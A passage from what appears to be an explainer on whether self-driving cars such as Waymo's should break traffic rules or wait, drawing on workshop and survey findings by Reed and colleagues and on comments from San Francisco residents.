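Taken literally, the last of these would mean never running the bus, just as "safety first" would mean never driving the car. People who agree with it presumably mean that a vehicle shouldn't take *unreasonable* risks to save time, but they would disagree about which risks are unreasonable. A survey about general principles can't reveal this disagreement.

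In the study's workshops, participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. In the survey, however, people preferred the vehicle to break a rule if obeying it would cause an injury. Reed and colleagues think some differences between answers may come from how people understood the scenario, and they recommend further research. Neither answer settles what Waymo should do behind the truck, because nobody gets hurt if the car waits. The car can either break a rule or wait, which also delays everyone behind it.

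A sceptic could add that the public is no better than an engineer at choosing a following distance, and that companies update their software far more often than anyone could hold a workshop. People may also approve of restraint in a survey and then complain when the car gets stuck. Cossette Drossler, who lives in San Francisco, told Bindley that she doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street. She rolls through stop signs herself when she thinks it's safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk.

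As a next step, Reed and colleagues propose showing people simulated vehicles in carefully controlled scenes and asking whether the driving is acceptable, which would avoid some of these problems. Regulators could use the answers to set limits that last through many software updates, such as how far a pedestrian must be from the car before it moves off. The answers would depend heavily on whether the camera showed the passenger's view or the pedestrian's. Jeffries, riding in the back seat, found that Waymo's cars had come to drive as well as an Uber driver or better, while Schreiber saw the same driving style from the crosswalk.
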